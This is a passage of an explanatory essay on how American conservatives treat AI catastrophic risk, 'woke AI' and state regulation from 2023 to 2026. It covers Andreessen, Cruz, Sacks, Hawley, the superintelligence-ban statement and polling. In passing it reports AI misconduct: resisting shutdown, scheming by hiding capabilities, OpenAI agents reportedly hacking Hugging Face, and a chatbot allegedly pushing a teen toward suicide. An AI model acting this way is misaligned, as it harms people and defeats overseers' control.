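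Musk had earlier asked whose morality an AI should have. His answer was now American morality, or the parts of it he likes, and he acknowledged that people elsewhere do not all share it. This is a better plan for human survival than curiosity alone, because an AI that valued people's freedom would have a reason to leave them alive. But "merit-based" is a term used by one side in the American argument over DEI.

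## Other conservatives on catastrophic risk and "woke AI", 2023 to 2026

Some of Musk's closest allies think his fear of AI is misplaced. Marc Andreessen's investment firm invested in xAI and in Musk's purchase of Twitter, yet his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called AI a future "control layer", argues against fears like Musk's. Andreessen, David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have all linked AI safety to censorship or woke AI, but they also oppose safety laws for reasons unrelated to chatbots' politics.

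### Monopoly, China and censorship

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a category error. He argues that evolution made living things fight to survive, while AI is code that people write, own and control, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also complains that people who predict doom can't say what evidence would prove them wrong. That is a fair criticism of some of them, but his point about evolution doesn't address Bostrom's argument that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct.

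Andreessen then borrows an economist's story about Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it gave them the market. He compares the Baptists to people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers to executives who would profit from rules that keep new companies out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, citing the biggest American banks, which grew after the reforms that followed the 2008 crash.

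He discusses censorship under a separate heading. He accepts that every country bans some material, such as child pornography, but expects any system of restrictions to keep growing, as he thinks moderation did on social networks. He thinks the greatest danger is that China achieves global dominance in AI, so he wants American companies to build it as fast as they can.

The essay therefore mostly keeps the two meanings of safety apart and rejects regulation for both. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he described as a long campaign to demoralise society. That list conflates the two meanings, but he had already made his case against regulation without conflating them.

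In the summer of 2024, in remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" because nobody had seen such damage. He said that wealthy companies exaggerate the danger, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the resulting bureaucracy. He said this would benefit incumbents and consultants and drive innovation to China. He preferred narrow laws against visible harms such as fake explicit images. But when he listed what the new bureaucracy was supposed to prevent, he put disinformation and bias beside "the entire annihilation of the human race".

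At the same session, the committee approved a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the committee also adopted an amendment by Cruz to stop federal agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". The amendment targeted rules about fairness, not the testing of models, which suggested how a conservative could treat "woke AI" and catastrophic risk as separate subjects.

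Cruz did not take that approach himself. In September 2024 he questioned RAND, the research institute that later advised xAI on biological weapons, about its role in drafting Biden's AI order. He also asked about every federal grant it had received for work on misinformation or AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), whose full title mentions a "censorship agenda". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* says he wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, had broken the law on foreign agents. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls another target, the Future of Privacy Forum, a "woke AI nonprofit" and accuses it of supporting rules that police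 speech.

In June 2025 Cruz said that Governor Newsom had vetoed California's AI bill because it was "so left-wing", according to The Daily BS (2025). He evidently meant SB 1047, which Musk had supported and which contained no rule on bias or offensive speech. Cruz's claim that Colorado's law made AI "the left's DEI police" had more basis, because that law did regulate discrimination. xAI later sued over it.

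Sacks made similar charges in October 2025, when he was Trump's adviser on AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks's reply that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Later that week he accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through states run by Democrats.

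Amodei rejected the charges and said he agreed with Vice President Vance about AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei's best evidence was SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had just supported. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it was unlikely to crush start-ups. It also deals with catastrophes, so it was unlikely to spread woke AI. Sacks had a better argument about the combined cost of complying with many different state laws, which would be harder for a small company to bear than for Anthropic.

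On 13 September 2026, the day after Musk wrote "Dario is right", David Sacks answered Amodei's call for a slowdown in a post that did not mention woke AI. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and needed nobody's permission. He objected to suspending antitrust law, which he said would let the two companies form a cartel. He also objected to making competitors behind the frontier answer to the same evaluators, and said that one of these, METR, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent.

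Sacks thought that ordinary law and customers already gave the companies enough reason to be careful, because a company whose AI caused a damaging cyberattack would face enormous product liability claims, and buyers avoid unpredictable models. He called it "blackmail of the public and the political system" to demand regulation in exchange for slowing down. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* also quotes this passage.

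Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have too little reason to spend money to prevent the accident, and no one could sue it if the accident killed everybody.

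Sacks's argument about China is also in tension with his advice. He told CBS that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. A voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would carry some of the same risk, though he could answer that companies can reverse a voluntary decision faster than Congress can repeal a law. In the same interview he said that Amodei should explain how to make advanced AI safe or let someone else run Anthropic. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who builds technology they call dangerous, including Musk.

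Some conservative criticism was more personal. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei possibly the country's most annoying chief executive and identified him as "the effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider preventing extinction by AI a top priority. A reader who distrusts the movement may dismiss the warning because of who gave it, but the label doesn't address the July attack on Hugging Face.

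### The vote on state AI laws

In March 2025 Musk said on Senator Cruz's podcast that the chance of AI annihilating humanity was between 10% and 20%. Two months later Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which legislators then made a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the measure from Trump's spending bill, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

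The count makes the opposition look stronger than it was. The weekend before, Cruz had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which he said Trump had called "a terrific agreement". After Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz gave up and voted with the majority. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the provision, opposed the spending bill as a whole.

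Few of the Republicans who defeated the ban were talking about extinction. Blackburn said that the states were protecting children and entertainers while Congress did nothing. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025), Tennessee's attorney general feared that the ban would put at risk the state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a musician's voice. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led a majority of Republican governors in defending states' right to make their own rules. Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

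Anger about censorship was another motive for opposing the ban, though Cruz had expected that anger to build support for it. MarketBeat reported that conservatives who believed social networks had stifled speech during the pandemic did not want to give technology companies a free pass on AI. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Blackburn's warning that the ban could let those companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

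Cruz still blamed the left, saying that those who hated his plan included China, Newsom and left-wing activists who hoped to "mandate woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors and legislators who also hated it. The Texas Tribune (2025) had named four Republican senators, Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, among the plan's most ardent opponents.

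Musk attacked the same spending bill that June over its cost, but he does not appear to have taken a prominent position on its AI provision. By that November, xAI still had no public stance on such federal overrides. His support for SB 1047 implies that he should have opposed the ban, which would have made a state law like it hard to enforce, but the ban would also have protected xAI from the Colorado law.

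### Conservatives who fear a loss of control

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has gone further than any other senator in his party. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. The fine for refusing, or for releasing a model without taking part, would be at least $1 million a day.

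The bill covers the dangers Musk talks about most. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend or defeating attempts to shut it down. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving those makers, for example by hiding what the model can do. The department would also study whether AI might become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill does not mention bias, misinformation or offensive answers.

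Critics have overstated the bill's powers. It only directs officials to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", but Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) says the department could nationalise a technology it considered too risky. The department can't even block a model that fails its tests, because a developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for may release its model anyway. In that respect the bill is weaker than SB 1047, which would have banned a release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

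Sen. Josh Hawley presented the bill as a check on large technology companies. In his office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), he stressed national security, civil liberties and workers. He has distrusted these companies for years. In 2019 he introduced a bill that would have made big social networks prove their political neutrality to keep their legal protection for what users post. Like Musk, he opposes progressive bias and fears a loss of control over AI, but he trusts no company to solve either problem.

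He also supports some content safeguards. His GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies check users' ages. Its Republican co-sponsors include Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee. Civil liberties groups object that the age checks could link every conversation to a person's identity, which should worry anyone who fears surveillance of speech. Many conservatives evidently judge limits on what a chatbot may tell children differently from limits on what it may tell adults.

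In October 2025, a broader group of conservatives signed a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing such AI, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the radio host Glenn Beck, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Musk, who had signed the institute's 2023 letter, was not among the prominent signatories it announced.

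Evangelical leaders gave moral and religious reasons for concern about superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Johnnie Moore, who called creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Walter Kim worried about building them without "morally informed parameters". Both wanted AI that helps people in specific ways, such as by curing diseases.

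A union that wants to save jobs and a scientist who fears extinction can both sign a call to keep people in control, so a signature does not prove that someone expects extinction. In March 2026 Bannon and Beck also endorsed a list of AI priorities that included keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. A spokesman for the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

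Tucker Carlson told Joe Rogan in 2024 that if AI might enslave or destroy people, it would make sense to blow up the data centres. In a 2025 interview, he pressed Sam Altman on who had chosen ChatGPT's moral views and whether they had any religious basis. Carlson shares both of Musk's complaints, but Musk wants to build a better AI, while Carlson sounded more willing to do without AI.

Republican governors have said less about catastrophe. Ron DeSantis of Florida has argued that a president can't cancel state AI laws by executive order, and in March 2026 he directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute. Their joint project trains crisis counsellors and provides a form for reporting harm from AI companions (see the notice listed with Hardin). Spencer Cox of Utah has also defended state laws as a way to protect children and families. Neither man's record shows that he worries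 mainly about AI escaping human control.

In 2026 more Republicans in Congress took up that danger, especially after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three House measures with a Republican sponsor:

- Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act, introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
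- Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, with the Democrat Ted Lieu, would make developers keep a way to shut their most advanced systems down.
- Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act, with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents.

Even Cruz changed his emphasis. In 2025 he argued that the country must both win the AI race and manage its risks, in remarks covered by the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, and said that losing to China would be "devastating for global values". Government Technology also described him opposing a bill by John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, that would have had NIST monitor dangerous AI, on the grounds that such bills rested on far-fetched warnings. But the Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he said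 on the television programme *The View* that he was writing legislation on "catastrophic risks" with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

This did not quickly produce a law. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

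### Whether Musk persuaded them

None of these politicians and broadcasters seems to have said publicly that Musk changed their mind about catastrophe, and Bannon would be the least likely to. In January 2025 he called Musk "truly evil" in a quarrel over immigration, and he regards the wealthy men who run tech companies as a threat to ordinary workers. He had also promoted Joe Allen, a writer on his *War Room* programme who opposes transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Musk's plan to connect brains to computers is an obvious example of what Allen and Bannon dislike.

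Hawley attacks transhumanism too, and he came to AI after years of fighting social networks. Long before ChatGPT, Beck had talked on his programmes about machines overtaking people and about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. The timing suggests that Cruz was influenced by the summer's incidents and by Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation alarmed Congress that September. Cruz had still proposed his ban on state laws after Musk gave his estimate on the podcast.

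Carlson is the most likely exception, because Musk spent much of their 2023 interview explaining the danger to him. But Carlson was already willing to stop a technology in 2018, when he said he would ban self-driving trucks to save drivers' jobs. Musk has probably had more influence through his money. His 2015 donation helped establish the Future of Life Institute as a funder of AI safety research, and the institute later brought Bannon, Beck and the evangelicals into the same campaign as the scientists.

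### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Republican voters are more willing to regulate AI than Sacks is. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that in the spring of 2025 more than half of them believed AI would threaten humanity's future. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 48% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats would ban more powerful AI if the only alternative was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which ran that poll, campaigns for regulation, but RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reported equally strong support for regulation in a university survey.

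Polls from 2026 appear in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
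| AI Policy Institute | 19–21 January 2025, 1,228 people | Companies should take safety measures and get a government board's approval before release | 74% | 74% |
| UMass Amherst | April 2025, national sample | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% |
| UMass Amherst | Same poll | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% |
| University of Maryland | 30 July–7 August 2025, 1,202 adults | Government should certify AI | 84% | 81% |
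| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Rules should put the public interest before innovation | 77% | 83% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026, US adults | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |
| University of Georgia | 7–15 October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, instead of companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% |

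The wording explains much of the variation. Few people will oppose "the public interest", so the Fox result is weak evidence of support for any particular law. The gap between the parties in that poll is also small enough that it may be partly due to chance. The Georgia question set government against companies, which is closer to the usual argument between the parties, and the gap was 21 points. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they accounted for ideology and other traits. But ideology and party overlap so much that this finding doesn't explain away the 12-point gap in their poll.

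The arguments about China appeal to Republicans. In the May 2026 AP-NORC survey, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently of other countries, while six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. Republicans were also likelier than Democrats to consider competing with China highly important, though most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were keener on speed than Democrats, but most still chose caution.

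These polls had no question about whether AI safety is a cover for censorship, so they can't measure how many conservatives believe it. But they suggest that the belief, however common, seldom turns Republicans against regulation. The government certification programme described in the Maryland survey would check AI for both security flaws and biased decisions, so it covers both meanings of safety. Cruz could easily have called that programme woke, but Republicans supported it slightly more than Democrats did.
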